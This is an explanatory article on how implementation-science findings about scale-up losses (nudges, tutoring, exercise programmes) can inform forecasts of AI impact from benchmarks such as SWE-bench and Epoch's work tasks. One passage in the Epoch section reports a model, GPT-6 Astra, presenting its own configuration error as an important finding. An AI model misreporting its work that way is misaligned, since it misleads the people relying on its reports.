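# Forecasting AI's Real-World Impact from Benchmark Scores Using Implementation Science

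## What a benchmark score shows and what implementation science studies

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release new models, and forecasters use the scores to estimate how AI will affect jobs, economic output and security. Implementation science is a branch of health research that studies how proven treatments and programmes enter routine use, and why they often achieve less there than in trials. The two fields developed separately, but in both, a good test result leaves open how much will change, and how soon, once ordinary people start using what was tested.

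### What a benchmark measures

SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, is a useful example because its tasks come from real work. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) reports that the benchmark contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives a fault report written in ordinary prose and a snapshot of the project's code from when the fault was reported. The model then has to write a patch, which is a change to the code that repairs the fault.

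A computer applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests that failed before must now pass, which is evidence that the fault is gone, and tests that passed before must still pass, which is evidence that the patch broke nothing else. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that the official rule counts a partial repair as a failure, just like no patch at all. The model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves. A nearly complete patch that would have saved a developer an afternoon therefore gets no credit, while a patch that passes every test gets full credit even if the project's maintainers would have rejected it as clumsy.

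Researchers use benchmarks because they cannot test a system on every input and in every setting it might meet. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a benchmark's value depends on whether its tasks resemble real use closely enough to predict how the system will perform there. Few people need software that sorts photographs into the particular categories of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, but ImageNet shaped the field because researchers took progress on it as a sign of broader progress.

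Forecasters like benchmark scores partly because running the same test on successive models gives them a series of numbers to extrapolate. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, observe that decision-makers rely on benchmarks because they are quantitative and easy to run at scale. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks vetted by professional developers, became standard in announcements of new models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also tracks and forecasts coding ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its own models.

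In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified because of contamination, meaning that test material had entered training data and models may have already seen the answers. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. Any forecast that extended the trend in scores would have partly reflected this leakage. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* also points to other weaknesses of measurement, such as sharp drops in performance after mild changes to the input and model rankings that shift with the choice of benchmarks.

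Even a clean score describes a model working on prepared tasks, with no users. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and found that systems with strong scores often failed to be reliably useful. The researchers gathered these cases to investigate the mismatch, so the cases show that it happens in several fields but not how common it is. Medicine has long had terms for something similar.

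### Efficacy and effectiveness

Efficacy is the effect of an intervention (a treatment, a programme, a tool) under favourable, controlled conditions, while effectiveness is its effect under ordinary conditions. In *Tempering implementation optimism*, Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues (2025) associate efficacy with the question "can it work?" and effectiveness with "does it work in practice?"

The contraceptive pill shows the difference between efficacy and effectiveness. Published estimates put first-year pregnancies at 0.3 per 100 users with perfect use (efficacy) and 7.0 per 100 with typical use (effectiveness). The CDC's *Contraception and Birth Control Methods* also gives 7% for typical use. The drug is the same, but people outside trials forget pills, run out of them, or cannot get to a clinic for more. The contraceptive implant, a small rod under the skin of the arm, requires no daily action,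 and its figures for perfect and typical use are both 0.1 per 100.

The drop in the pill's effectiveness from perfect to typical use looks large or small depending on how it is counted. Failures rise more than twentyfold, but the share of users who avoid pregnancy falls only from 99.7% to 93%. Neither comparison gives the effect of the pill, because some of those women would not have become pregnant anyway. Measuring that effect requires a group of similar people who used no contraception.

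Effectiveness also varies with the support around an intervention. *Three-Year Contraceptive Failure Rates During the HER Salt Lake Contraceptive Initiative* (Sanders, Carter and colleagues, 2026) followed 4,275 people in Utah who received counselling, their preferred method on the same day, and free refills for three years. Among the 1,065 who chose the pill, the first-year pregnancy rate was 1.9 per 100, well below the usual 7.0. Participants were not randomly assigned and knew that researchers were watching, so better support may not explain the whole improvement. Sanders and colleagues call the result a possible best case. Only 35% of the pill users were still on their original method after three years, and the pregnancy rates exclude what happened to people after they stopped.

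Nilsen and colleagues attribute the usual gap to who takes part and who delivers the intervention. Efficacy trials tend to recruit motivated participants with few complications, and their staff have training, time and someone checking their work, while ordinary clinics have competing priorities. Some of the gap remains even when a trial takes place in a realistic setting, because effectiveness studies often come with extra money, training or monitoring that ends with the study. Researchers therefore treat the distinction between efficacy and effectiveness trials as a matter of degree. One tool, PRECIS-2, rates a trial on nine features, including how closely the participants resemble typical patients and whether the trial uses typical resources.

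### Implementation science

Historians usually trace implementation science to evidence-based medicine, as *Bridging the Silos* recounts. That movement took shape in the early 1990s and urged clinicians to base decisions on the best current research, which electronic databases were making much easier to find. It assumed that good evidence would spread by itself. Fayaz-Bakhsh, Tania and colleagues (2026), in *What is Implementation Science*, cite the standard counterexample, which is that research evidence takes an average of 17 years to become routine clinical practice. This often-repeated figure is best taken as a rough indication of a long delay.

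The field got its own journal, *Implementation Science*, in 2006. Its founding editorial, *Welcome to Implementation Science* (Eccles and Mittman, 2006), defined implementation research as the scientific study of how to systematically bring research findings and other evidence-based practices into routine use. Eccles and Mittman wrote that research cannot change outcomes unless services and professionals adopt it. They also complained that journals usually printed only a study's final results, with little room for the context and preparation that would help others repeat a success.

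Fayaz-Bakhsh and colleagues reproduce an informal summary from a teaching paper by Curran, in which the intervention is called "the thing". Effectiveness researchers study whether the thing works. Implementation researchers study how best to help people and places do the thing, and their main outcomes are how much and how well they do it.

Those outcomes are separate from health or learning outcomes. If a school district buys a reading programme, the share of schools that start it and the share of lessons that teachers give as designed are implementation outcomes, while the pupils' reading scores are a learning outcome. Disappointing reading scores have at least two possible explanations: the programme does not work, or hardly anyone taught it properly. Researchers measure implementation separately because they cannot distinguish between these explanations from the scores alone.

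The most widely used list of implementation outcomes comes from a 2011 paper by Enola Proctor and colleagues, who named eight. In *Ten years of implementation outcomes research*, Proctor, Bunger and colleagues (2023) counted how often 400 studies had examined each one.

| Implementation outcome | What researchers measure | Share of the 400 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Whether the people involved find the intervention agreeable | 52.1% |
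| Fidelity | How closely delivery matches the design | 39.3% |
| Feasibility | Whether a given setting can carry it out | 38.6% |
| Adoption | The decision or first action to use it | 26.5% |
| Appropriateness | How well it seems to fit the setting or problem | 21.8% |
| Penetration, or reach | Recipients divided by everyone eligible | 16.0% |
| Sustainability, or sustainment | Whether the setting keeps it going | 15.8% |
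| Cost | The financial impact of the implementation effort | 7.8% |

This distribution is a problem for forecasters because reach, sustainment and cost matter most to the size of an eventual effect but were studied least. Two-thirds of the studies were observational, and few tested whether better implementation led to better health. The sample is also biased because every study in it cited the 2011 paper, but that seems unlikely to explain why cost came last.

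Implementation science has no single agreed set of measures. According to *Practical application of hybrid effectiveness–implementation studies for intervention research*, most of the common ones come from Proctor's list or the RE-AIM framework (reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance). Glasgow, Harden and colleagues (2019), in *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework*, explain that reach concerns individuals while adoption concerns settings and their staff, and that evaluators often confuse the two. For an AI tool, adoption would be a company buying licences, and reach would be the proportion of its employees who use them. Maintenance applies to both individuals and settings, and by convention researchers start to assess it six months after the intervention ends. One of the framework's examples, a programme for treating depression in US veterans' clinics, continued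 at ten of eleven sites after the study's funding ran out.

Researchers use RE-AIM to record what happened and the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) to work out why. CFIR's developers drew on 19 existing theories (*Implementation science in nutrition practice*) and sorted the factors that help or hinder implementation into five domains: the innovation itself, the outer setting, the inner setting, the individuals involved, and the process of implementation. *The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) User Guide* (Reardon, Damschroder and colleagues, 2025) lists 48 factors in the current version, which researchers can apply before a rollout to predict problems or afterwards to explain them. They mostly interview or survey staff and rate how strongly each factor helped or hindered. A forecaster can use these ratings to see where a rollout is likely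 to stall, but they don't provide a percentage to put in a model.

### From test result to aggregate effect

A drug's benefit can be lost at many steps in routine care. *When Pills Get a Pass and Lifestyle Treatments Don't* (Krachler, Norberg and colleagues, 2026) lists these steps for statins, which lower cholesterol. The doctor has to identify the right patient and prescribe correctly. The patient has to understand the advice, collect the drug, start it, take it regularly and keep taking it for years. Trials show that the active ingredient reduces cardiovascular risk when all this goes well. But adherence is around 50%, and Krachler and colleagues suspect that more than half of the benefit is lost in routine care.

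One can lay out a similar chain for an AI system. Take a model that writes software patches.

1. **Test result.** The model solves some share of the tasks on a benchmark.
2. **Performance on real tasks.** A developer gives it a fault in her own company's code, where nobody has prepared tests in advance, and either gets a patch she can use or does not.
3. **Adoption.** Some companies pay for the tool. Within those companies, some developers start using it.
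4. **Use as intended.** They give it the jobs it is good at and check what it produces, or they merge its patches unread. This is fidelity.
5. **Continued use.** A year later the training sessions and the free trial are over, and some people still use it while others have drifted back to their old habits.
6. **Aggregate effect.** Whatever gain is left, summed over everyone, including those who never touched the tool, appears in a firm's output, in national statistics, or in the number of security incidents.

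Each stage acts on what remains after the previous one, so several modest losses can combine into a large one, and a forecaster who wants a number has to find a way to multiply them. A stage can also produce a gain. Support raised the pill's performance in Utah, and Schwartz and Waters stress that people adapt and repurpose AI tools in ways that no test covered, some of which could be more useful than the intended use.

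The chain is based on an analogy in which a benchmark is to deployment as an efficacy trial is to rollout. Schwartz and Waters similarly liken most AI evaluation to a clinical trial without the epidemiology and safety monitoring that follow a drug into everyday use. The analogy has two obvious weak points. First, a benchmark has no control group. It scores a model's outputs against a fixed test set, whereas a randomised trial of AI, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines one, compares people who have access to the system with people who do not. Second, a drug's formula stays the same throughout a rollout, while developers change AI systems during adoption, so the version in use may be better or worse than the one tested.

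## How much of a proven effect survives scale-up

Researchers usually measure how much of a programme's effect survives a rollout by dividing its effect at scale by its effect in the earlier trial. If a reading course raised scores by 10 points in its trial and by 6 points across a whole school district, it retained 60% of its effect. The missing 40% is called the scale-up penalty, or voltage drop. Retention above 100% means the programme did better at scale, and negative retention means the effect changed direction.

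Few programmes have both a trial effect and an effect at scale to compare, because most never get past the trial. McKay, Macdonald and colleagues (2023), in *What is the ‘voltage drop’ when an effective health promoting intervention*, report that of about 400 physical activity programmes for older adults published over three decades, fewer than 2% reached a wider population. Some researchers follow the same programme from its trial to its rollout. Others compare the average effect in many small trials with the average effect in many large ones, which gives them more data but mixes different programmes.

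### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a small change to how an organisation presents a choice, such as a clearer letter or a reminder, that forbids nothing and barely affects what anything costs. Nudges are cheap, and more than 200 government teams around the world have adopted them.

In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos got the complete trial records of two such teams in the United States, one working with federal agencies and the other mostly with cities. The records included many trials that nobody had written up as a paper. DellaVigna and Linos kept the randomised trials that had a clear control group, no financial incentives and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got vaccinated or paid a fine. That left 126 trials covering 23 million people. They compared these with 26 trials from academic journals, covering about 505,000 people, taken from two earlier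 reviews and filtered by the same rules.

The average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials, so 16% of the effect remained.

That figure depends heavily on the unit, so a scale-up penalty doesn't mean much unless its unit is given. In the journal trials, 26.0% of people did the desired thing without a nudge, against 17.3% in the government trials. Relative to those rates, the average nudge produced a 33.4% increase in the journal trials and an 8.0% increase in the government ones, so 24% of the effect was retained. DellaVigna and Linos also report the effects in log odds, a scale on which going from 2% to 4% counts about the same as going from 33% to 50%. On that scale, the same trials have average effects of 0.50 and 0.27, so 54% of the effect was retained.

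The government nudges also differed from the journal ones. More than a quarter of the journal nudges involved face-to-face contact, and those raised take-up by 14.8 points on average. Fewer than 1% of the government nudges involved such contact, since most were emails, letters or postcards. The comparison shows how far the published literature overstates what a typical government nudge achieves, but it does not track the same nudge from a published study into government use.

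### Programmes followed from trial to rollout

Lane, McCrabb and colleagues (2021), in *How effective are physical activity interventions when they are scaled-up*, followed individual physical activity programmes that had been deliberately extended to more people after a successful randomised trial. Their search returned 5,441 titles, from which they identified ten programmes. Only six had measured activity comparably in both the trial and the scaled-up version, which gave nine comparisons. The median share of the trial effect retained at scale was 58.8%, with a range from 25% to 132%.

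A programme's effect can shrink for one group and grow for another in a larger trial. Healthy Dads, Healthy Kids, an Australian course for fathers and their children, added 2,139 steps a day for fathers and 1,228 for children in its first trial. In the larger trial, it added 1,258 for fathers and 1,625 for children, or 59% and 132% of the original effects.

Some of the nine comparisons are weaker than others. In two of the six programmes, the larger study had no control group, and the researchers measured people at different times in the smaller and larger studies. Those programmes retained 31% and 26% of their original effect, two of the three lowest figures. Without them, the median rises to 68.7%.

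Lane and colleagues modelled their method on an earlier review of obesity programmes, which found that programmes retained a median of 51.3% of their effect at scale. In *Understanding and Quantifying the Scale-Up Penalty*, Yohros and Welsh (2019) found six studies of early childhood programmes meant to prevent later offending. The penalties, meaning the share of the effect lost, mostly ran from 0 to 50%, though one study had figures from below zero (a gain) to 71%. Yohros and Welsh say the studies "assigned" these penalties, so the range should not be read as six measured before-and-after comparisons.

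McKay and colleagues studied Choose to Move, a Canadian programme that helps inactive older people exercise and meet others. They compared its first expansion, of 56 courses, with a second of 165. Across all outcomes, the second expansion retained a median of 52.6% of the first's effect. The first expansion had probably already weakened the programme's effect, so this figure is best read as the share retained at one further step of scale-up. Both effects are changes in participants from before to after the programme, measured without a control group.

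Papers on scale-up sometimes confuse the share of an effect that was lost with the share that was retained, so anyone collecting these percentages has to check which one each figure represents. Lane and colleagues write in their introduction that the crime programmes had effects 55% lower at scale, but in their discussion that the programmes retained 55%. McKay and colleagues cite Lane and colleagues as finding effects 60% smaller, when nearly 60% was the share retained. They also call their own figure of 52.6% a "voltage drop" in their abstract, although they define it in their methods as the share retained. The confusion matters little near 50%, but if a retained share of 25% is misread as the share lost, a programme that lost three-quarters of its effect appears to have kept three-quarters.

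### Pilot studies and tutoring

An effect can shrink before rollout, between a small pilot and the larger trial that follows it. In *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?*, Von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues (2024) matched 47 pilot studies with their larger trials, covering programmes on smoking, alcohol, interpersonal violence, and behaviour that spreads sexually transmitted infections. For each pair, they recorded whether the pilot had features that a larger trial would struggle to copy, such as delivery by highly trained experts, which they call risks of generalizability bias.

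Programmes retained between 33% and 49% of the pilot effect when a given feature was absent, between −24% and 70% when the pilot had the feature and the larger trial dropped it, and between 26% and 104% when both studies had it. Von Klinggraeff and colleagues call these figures "penalties", but each is the share of the pilot effect retained. Each range covers several analyses, one for each feature, and some of them rest on very few pairs of studies.

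Tutoring has been tested in far more trials, though mostly of different programmes. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 265 randomised trials and found an average effect on test scores of 0.42 standard deviations, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the range to about the 66th percentile. Among American programmes that used independent standardised tests, the average effect was 0.21 for those with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 for those with 1,000 or more. An effect of 0.16 would lift the middle pupil to about the 56th percentile. Where possible, the paper used intention-to-treat effects, which average over every pupil offered tutoring, including those who rarely turned up, so poor attendance in a large programme reduces the measured effect.

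Even 0.16 may be too high. THE Journal's *You've Paid for Tutoring. Here's How to Make Sure It Works* (2025) describes a study of more than 17,000 pupils in which the effects were only 0.06 to 0.09. Another large programme produced a single small gain and no improvement in course grades. Afterwards, Kraft told The Hechinger Report that he had paid too little attention to whether the earlier programmes resembled tutoring at scale after the pandemic.

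The table converts the main results to the share retained.

| Comparison | Source | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|
| Journal nudges and government nudges | DellaVigna and Linos | 16% in percentage points, 54% in log odds |
| Six physical activity programmes, nine measures | Lane and colleagues | Median 58.8%, range 25% to 132% |
| Scaled-up obesity programmes | Earlier review, cited by Lane and colleagues | Median 51.3% |
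| Early crime prevention, six studies | Yohros and Welsh | Mostly 50% to 100%, one study from 29% to over 100% |
| Choose to Move, second expansion against first | McKay and colleagues | Median 52.6% |
| Pilots and larger trials, given feature absent | von Klinggraeff and colleagues | 33% to 49% |
| All tutoring trials and US programmes for 400 to 999 pupils | Kraft and colleagues | 50% |
| All tutoring trials and US programmes for 1,000 pupils or more | Kraft and colleagues | 38% |

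### When the first estimate was too high

Part of the drop in these figures occurs because the first trial overestimated the programme's effect, not because the programme became less effective.

Suppose a programme truly raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and 100 teams each run a trial of it with a standard error of 0.1, so chance typically moves a trial's result by about 0.1 in either direction. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 0.196 or more. About 52 of the 100 teams get a significant result. If journals publish only those 52 results, the average published effect is about 0.28.

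Now suppose a government repeats the programme perfectly, with equally good staff and similar pupils, and enrols so many pupils that chance hardly affects the result. It measures an effect of 0.2. The effect retained is 0.2 divided by 0.277, or 72%, even though the programme works as well as before.

The general formula is short. For a true effect θ and a standard error s, the average of the significant positive results is

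θ + s × φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c)), where c = 1.96 − θ/s.

Here φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c, and Φ(c) is the area under the curve to the left of c. In the example, c is −0.04 and the fraction is 0.77, so selection raises the printed average 0.077 above the true effect. With four times as many participants, the standard error halves to 0.05, nearly every trial is significant, and a perfect repeat retains 99% of the printed average. If the true effect is only 0.1 and the standard error stays at 0.1, the printed average is 0.25 and a perfect repeat retains 40% of it.

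The journal trials of nudges resemble this example. Their median treatment group had 484 people, against 10,006 in the government trials. A typical journal trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, while a typical government trial could detect 0.8. DellaVigna and Linos also looked at the strongest result in each journal paper, which cleared the significance threshold by up to one standard error in nine papers and fell short by up to one standard error in only two. The government trials had no such jump at the threshold, as one would expect from a complete set of records.

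From this pattern DellaVigna and Linos estimated that trials without a significant result were ten times less likely to be published. This estimate covers the decisions of journal editors and also those of researchers, who may never write up a dull result. Correcting for this selection lowers the average effect of the journal nudges on take-up from 8.7 points to 3.9, with a standard error of 1.9 points. Selection therefore accounts for about 70% of the gap between the journal and government results. This 2022 figure replaces the conclusion of the working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), that selection could account for the whole gap. Taken at face value, the corrected average raises the share of the effect that survives scale-up from 16% to 36%.

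Publication selection also affects the reviews that follow individual programmes. Lane and colleagues admitted a programme only if its first trial had found a significant improvement in some measure of physical activity. This is a sensible way to pick programmes worth expanding, but it favours trials that overestimated the effect by chance, so the measured effect would tend to fall at scale-up even if the programmes worked as well as before. If the first trials had been as inflated as those in the worked example, a median of 58.8% would mean that programmes really kept about 82% of their effect. The true inflation is unknown, and it may be smaller because the significant measure was not always the one that the reviewers compared. In SCORES, an Australian school programme, neither of the two measures they compared had been significant in the first trial.

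Pilot effects probably shrink the most at scale-up, because pilots are small and researchers use them to win funding for larger studies. In the pairs that von Klinggraeff and colleagues examined, programmes lost 51% to 67% of the pilot effect even where the pilot lacked the feature under study, so that feature is unlikely to explain the loss. Von Klinggraeff and colleagues warn that pilots may be more prone to selective reporting, which would exaggerate the drop.

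The evidence on tutoring is less clear. Kraft and colleagues found mixed signs of publication selection, and they raise another reason small studies can overstate effects. Researchers usually express an effect in standard deviations of the scores in their own study. Small programmes often choose similar pupils, whose scores vary less, so the same gain produces a larger effect. A gain of four points is 0.4 standard deviations where the standard deviation is 10, and 0.27 where it is 15. Some of the decline from 0.42 to 0.16 may therefore come from more varied pupils in the large programmes rather than from smaller gains in learning.

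### Losses that are real

In *The Voltage Effect* (2022), the economist John List gives five reasons why promising ideas fail to scale. The early result may have been a false positive. The people in the trial may not resemble the wider population. Success may have depended on something nobody can reproduce in bulk, such as an exceptional teacher. Wide use may have side effects that change the outcome. The cost may rise too steeply. The last four would reduce what a programme achieves for the money even if the first trial was accurate.

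The staff who deliver a programme often change when it is scaled up. *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases* (Beets, Weaver and colleagues, 2020) compared 39 pilots of childhood obesity programmes with the larger trials that followed. In 19 of the pairs, the people delivering the pilot had a different level of expertise from those in the larger trial. The paper also describes cases in which researchers suspected that such a change had weakened their results. In a 2008 trial of a programme to make children more active, one specialist physical education teacher gave all the lessons at three schools, with 19 lessons over ten months. In a 2011 version, ordinary class teachers gave six lessons over seven weeks.

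Support for staff also tends to shrink. During the trial of CATCH, an American school health programme, consultants visited each school about every two weeks for two and a half years to watch lessons, teach alongside the teachers and encourage them. They made 3,089 visits, averaging 52 minutes each. A later version gave schools no continuing support on site. Programmes usually cut this support to save money. In another school programme, a consultant who spent one day a week in each school made up 66% of the trial's cost.

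Beets and colleagues found that expert delivery, extra support and a different programme length in the pilot were each associated with a fall in effect size of between 0.32 and 0.35 standard deviations. In the other health fields, von Klinggraeff and colleagues found a weaker pattern. The effect fell by 0.38 on average where the larger trial dropped one of these features, by 0.24 where neither study had it and by 0.19 where both did. This order is what one would expect if the features matter, but the differences are small, the estimates are imprecise, and researchers do not assign these features at random. The studies give good reason to ask who delivered a programme in its trial, but they are a poor basis for calculating exactly how much its effect will shrink.

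Kraft and colleagues suspect that as tutoring programmes grow, they also move from the pupils who stand to gain most to those who gain somewhat less. They found that larger programmes had more pupils per tutor and fewer hours of tutoring, and that recent studies often describe poorer delivery at scale. Philip Oreopoulos, an economist who has evaluated large tutoring programmes, told The Hechinger Report that the early months were a series of fires to put out, with hiring going badly and tutors not doing what the organisers wanted.

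Sometimes the measured effect falls only because the comparison group improves. In tutoring trials before the pandemic, pupils in the control group often got no extra help. Afterwards, many American schools gave everyone extra maths and reading periods, whether or not they had a tutor. The same tutoring then adds less to what a pupil would have learned anyway. A forecaster could easily mistake the smaller effect for poor delivery, but better delivery would not fix it.

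A programme can lose some of its effect simply by growing. Economists use the term general-equilibrium effects for changes in prices, jobs or other people's behaviour that appear only when a programme becomes large. A course that helps 100 people find work may do little for employment when 100,000 people take it, because many of them are competing for the same vacancies. DellaVigna and Linos did not have to consider such effects, since a reminder letter to one person seldom affects anyone else.

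An effect found in small trials can disappear when a government takes over the programme, as happened with contract teachers in Kenya. Earlier experiments had found that hiring extra teachers on short contracts raised test scores. When the Kenyan government planned to do this nationwide, Tessa Bold and colleagues built a randomised trial into the expansion, across 192 schools. A charity ran the scheme in some schools and the education ministry ran it in others. Test scores rose in the charity's schools and did not change in the ministry's. In their 2018 paper, Bold and colleagues traced the difference to weak administration and to political pressures set off by the national expansion, pressures that small trials could not have revealed. Publication selection cannot explain the gap, because the charity and the ministry ran the same scheme at the same time.

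Some of the remaining gap between journal and government nudges is probably also real. After DellaVigna and Linos adjusted for publication selection, the type of nudge explained most of what was left. Government teams used personal contact and redesigned choices less often, and these tend to have larger effects. They also reported a larger difference than academics did between the designs they wanted and the ones they ended up with. An agency that sends a million letters cannot easily replace them with personal conversations. Involving academics made no visible difference, as the 24 government trials with university faculty on the team had an average effect of 1.0 points.

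### Programmes that lost nothing

Gains at scale are less common than losses. Lane and colleagues' review found two, one among the children in Healthy Dads, Healthy Kids and the other in EuroFIT, which grew out of a health course for male fans at Scottish football clubs and expanded to four countries. EuroFIT's effect on the men's physical activity started out weaker than the original course's but held up better, at 69% of the original effect after twelve weeks and 106% twelve months after the start.

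Choose to Move's organisers improved one outcome, social isolation, by adding a fifth group meeting, encouraging participants to exchange contact details, and training the coaches to help people make friends. Participants' isolation fell almost twice as much as in the earlier expansion. At the same time, the organisers cut individual check-ins from ten to six and stopped requiring coaches to be certified fitness leaders or kinesiologists. McKay and colleagues conclude that "voltage drop is not inevitable", but without a control group they cannot rule out that some participants would have become less isolated anyway.

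Keeping the original conditions can also preserve the effect. Von Klinggraeff and colleagues found that when the research team delivered the programme in both the pilot and the larger trial, the larger trials had 104% of the pilots' effect. This was their only analysis in which the larger trials did better. It is little help to a health service that cannot send researchers everywhere. Keeping a programme's recommended features may be more practical, since Kraft and colleagues found that tutoring programmes with a package of such features lost less of their effect as they grew. In the study that THE Journal describes, the largest effect came from a New Mexico district whose pupils got more than 2,000 minutes of tutoring a year, or roughly an hour a week, and gained about three and a half months of learning.

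Planning for scale from the beginning may also help. Lane and colleagues noticed that programmes designed for expansion tended to lose less of their effect. However, one of these, the children's programme Go4Fun, retained only 26%, and six programmes are too few to be sure. Large organisations have an advantage over small trials because they can test several versions and adopt the best. The 1.4-point average for government nudges includes letters that failed, which an agency can stop sending.

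### What a forecaster can assume

For an effect from a published trial, usually a fairly small one with a significant result, a fair central guess is that about half will survive at scale. The medians for physical activity, obesity and Choose to Move are all between 51% and 59%, and large tutoring programmes retained 38% to 50% of the overall average. For a single programme, a range of 25% to 75% is defensible. It includes both tutoring figures and seven of the nine physical activity comparisons; the other two were above 100%. It excludes the nudges if their effects are measured in percentage points, and the recent tutoring study, whose effects were only 14% to 21% of the 0.42 average. A forecast should therefore allow some chance of almost no effect and some chance of a larger effect than in the trial.

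The share of an effect expected to survive scale-up should depend on the first trial. It should be well above half for a large trial run in ordinary workplaces or schools, with ordinary staff and a published plan, and below half for a pilot that its own inventors delivered to a few dozen volunteers. Anyone who has already corrected the trial's estimate for publication selection should use a smaller discount, because the 50% includes much of that correction.

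These percentages apply to measured effects on people, such as the hours an AI tool saves its users in a randomised trial, and not to benchmark scores. Halving a model's 80% score on a programming benchmark gives a number that does not describe anything that happens in a software company.

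## From benchmark tasks to real work

Researchers can see how far a benchmark score overstates a model's usefulness by showing work that passed the benchmark to the people who would have to accept it on the job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this for SWE-bench Verified in March 2026.

### Patches that pass and patches that maintainers accept

METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. Those three projects supply 95 of its 500 tasks. METR then collected patches that five models had already written for those tasks. The oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025.

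Each patch became a pull request, a proposal to add a change to a project. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from the models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the code. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. METR counted a patch as a success only if it passed the tests and a maintainer accepted it.

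Maintainers have different tastes, so a rejection does not always mean that the patch is bad. To measure this noise, METR gave them 47 of the original human-written patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks and maintainers accept 24 of its patches, the raw gap is 36 percentage points. Dividing 24% by 0.68 gives about 35%, which reduces the gap to about 25 points.

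Across the five models, the corrected gap averaged 24.2 points (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 before the correction. Even after the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The correction assumes that maintainers judge good patches equally strictly whether they come from a model or a person. But a maintainer could have recognised an old human patch and approved it for that reason, which would raise the baseline and widen the gap. METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models because a real project would normally require tests.

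Maintainers rejected some patches for style, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other patches had more serious problems: they passed the tests but did not fix the reported fault, or they broke something else. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly by writing cleaner code, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

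METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt, whereas human contributors can revise their work after getting comments. A model told to follow the project's naming rules might have produced an acceptable patch minutes later, but the study counted its first version as a failure. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, and the models are now more than a year old. The 24-point gap measures how far a naive reading of the score overstated those models' performance without feedback, so a forecaster shouldn't subtract 24 points from a different model's score on a different benchmark.

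### Tests built from whole jobs

Programming is unusual in having tests. For most office work, the only way to grade a model is to have a person look at what it made. In February 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described an early version of this in which one of its researchers gave AI agents tasks from his own job, and they failed every one.

In the larger October 2026 version, six models each received eleven tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research on AI data centres (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. It got one attempt and no human help. Staff graded the results against a rubric, a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to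 automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

Most of the failures were errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer made a simple one.

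In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level that Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre. One employer wrote and graded the few tasks, so the exact averages would probably differ elsewhere. Still, a forecaster with only the index would have expected the two leaders to be about equally useful to Epoch.

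A model can score 65% on a rubric and still finish almost no tasks. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability p. The chance of meeting all ten is p¹⁰, which is about 1% when p is 65%, 14% when p is 82% and 60% when p is 95%. Real requirements differ widely in difficulty and are not independent, since a model that misunderstands the brief will fail several at once. But whenever a job needs every part to be right, most of the growth in finished jobs comes after the average score is already high.

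Hong and colleagues add that partial work can be useful, but a person has to find and fix each mistake. This is also why 65% should not be compared with GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark that OpenAI quoted at the model's launch. The two figures count different things.

Two benchmarks apply the same idea to a wider range of work, and their results differ sharply. One is GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, with tasks that experienced professionals wrote from their own work. Other professionals compare a model's output with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first round, GPT-5 matched or beat the human in 38.8% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% that December.

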